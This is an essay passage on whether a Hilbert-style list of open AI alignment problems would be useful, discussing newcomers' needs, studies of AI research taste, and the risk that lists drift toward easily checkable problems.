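Prestige probably works much the same way in mathematics and AI alignment. *The most important unsolved problems in ethics* says that anyone who worked on one of Hilbert's problems "was doing respectable mathematics", and calls for a similar list for moral philosophy. Respectability may have been more valuable to alignment when few universities took it seriously. A list can add less respectability now that governments and large companies pay for the research.

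That post also says a list has a more practical use, since new graduate students often have no idea what to write about. Newcomers to alignment have the same difficulty. Levine suggests starting on the problem about cooperating programs by taking two specific programs, letting them search for longer and longer proofs, and recording when they begin to cooperate. A beginner can do this without first settling the general question.

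Pomeranz worries that many newcomers join projects without knowing why anyone thought them worthwhile. Someone who replied to bpomo mainly blames the training programmes, and says beginners should spend a few days reading the arguments for and against a line of research before they start. A list of questions with no explanation could make this problem worse. Hilbert explained why his problems mattered, and alignment researchers need such explanations more because they disagree about what the dangers are.

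People who write alignment lists also tend to choose ripe problems. *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment* proposes prizes that people would win "quickly", so that the organisers can offer more. That makes sense if the aim is to build momentum, but quick solutions would be poor evidence of the list's influence, as with Hilbert's third problem.

### If AI does the solving

If a researcher takes one month to state a problem well and another 24 to solve it, stating it is 4% of the work. If AI reduces the solving to a week of the researcher's time, stating the problem becomes about 80% of the work. By this argument, good lists become more valuable as AI improves. MICDE's *A proposed public registry* (2026), from the University of Michigan, draws this lesson from the Erdős problems and calls for a similar collection for all of science. The Fields medallists' worry about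 answers that nobody understands would still apply, and it is more serious for a method that people have to rely on to control AI.

The argument depends on AI remaining worse at choosing what to work on than at doing the work. The study by Jaffe and Sherburn is the best evidence that AI is catching up on at least part of the choosing. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

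Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, and a human expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

However, choosing experiments is different from choosing problems. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compares the first to deciding how to climb a mountain and the second to deciding which mountain to climb. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models, and deliberately picked ones where success was easy to measure. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also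 classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none that used a truly new idea. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

AI models have been less impressive in studies of how they choose problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for a coin toss. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *rTaste* (2026), models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper. Most of the experiments were sound, but few opened a new direction.

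*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers later published. Some proposals resembled none of these papers, and experts judged them less feasible than human work that was similarly hard to anticipate. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a published paper describes work that someone managed to finish.

Models may soon catch up at judging research ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that eleven leading models did barely better than chance at judging research ideas in management, but that models trained on journals' past decisions did better than both these models and human experts. Alignment has far fewer such decisions to learn from, and a model trained on them would learn what the field already likes. It might be good at predicting which problems will become popular but poor at finding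 neglected ones, where a list has most to contribute.

### The pull of checkable problems

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, and AI has improved rapidly on these. In their own project, AI agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the result may not hold for long.

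If they are right, publishing a list of checkable alignment problems could reduce the share of effort that goes to questions that may matter more, such as what people should want from a superintelligent system. AI would solve many of the listed problems easily, the list would look like a great success, and companies and funders would have a reason to ask for more problems of the same kind. Alignment research already favours such problems. Arb Research admits that its review of the field mostly covers "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that one can already write a paper about. *AI safety prizes* says that some interpretability problems are suitable for cash prizes because progress is easy to verify, but that judging a prize for alignment would probably be subjective and laborious.

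Pomeranz's plan would add to this pull, since he rejects "scalable oversight" as an entry and wants a measurable outcome in its place. But he also suggests a longer companion document that would include outcomes participants valued highly but could not specify. That seems worth doing for any alignment list. If AI takes over most of the checkable problems, researchers will have more time to work on the others, provided someone has written them down.
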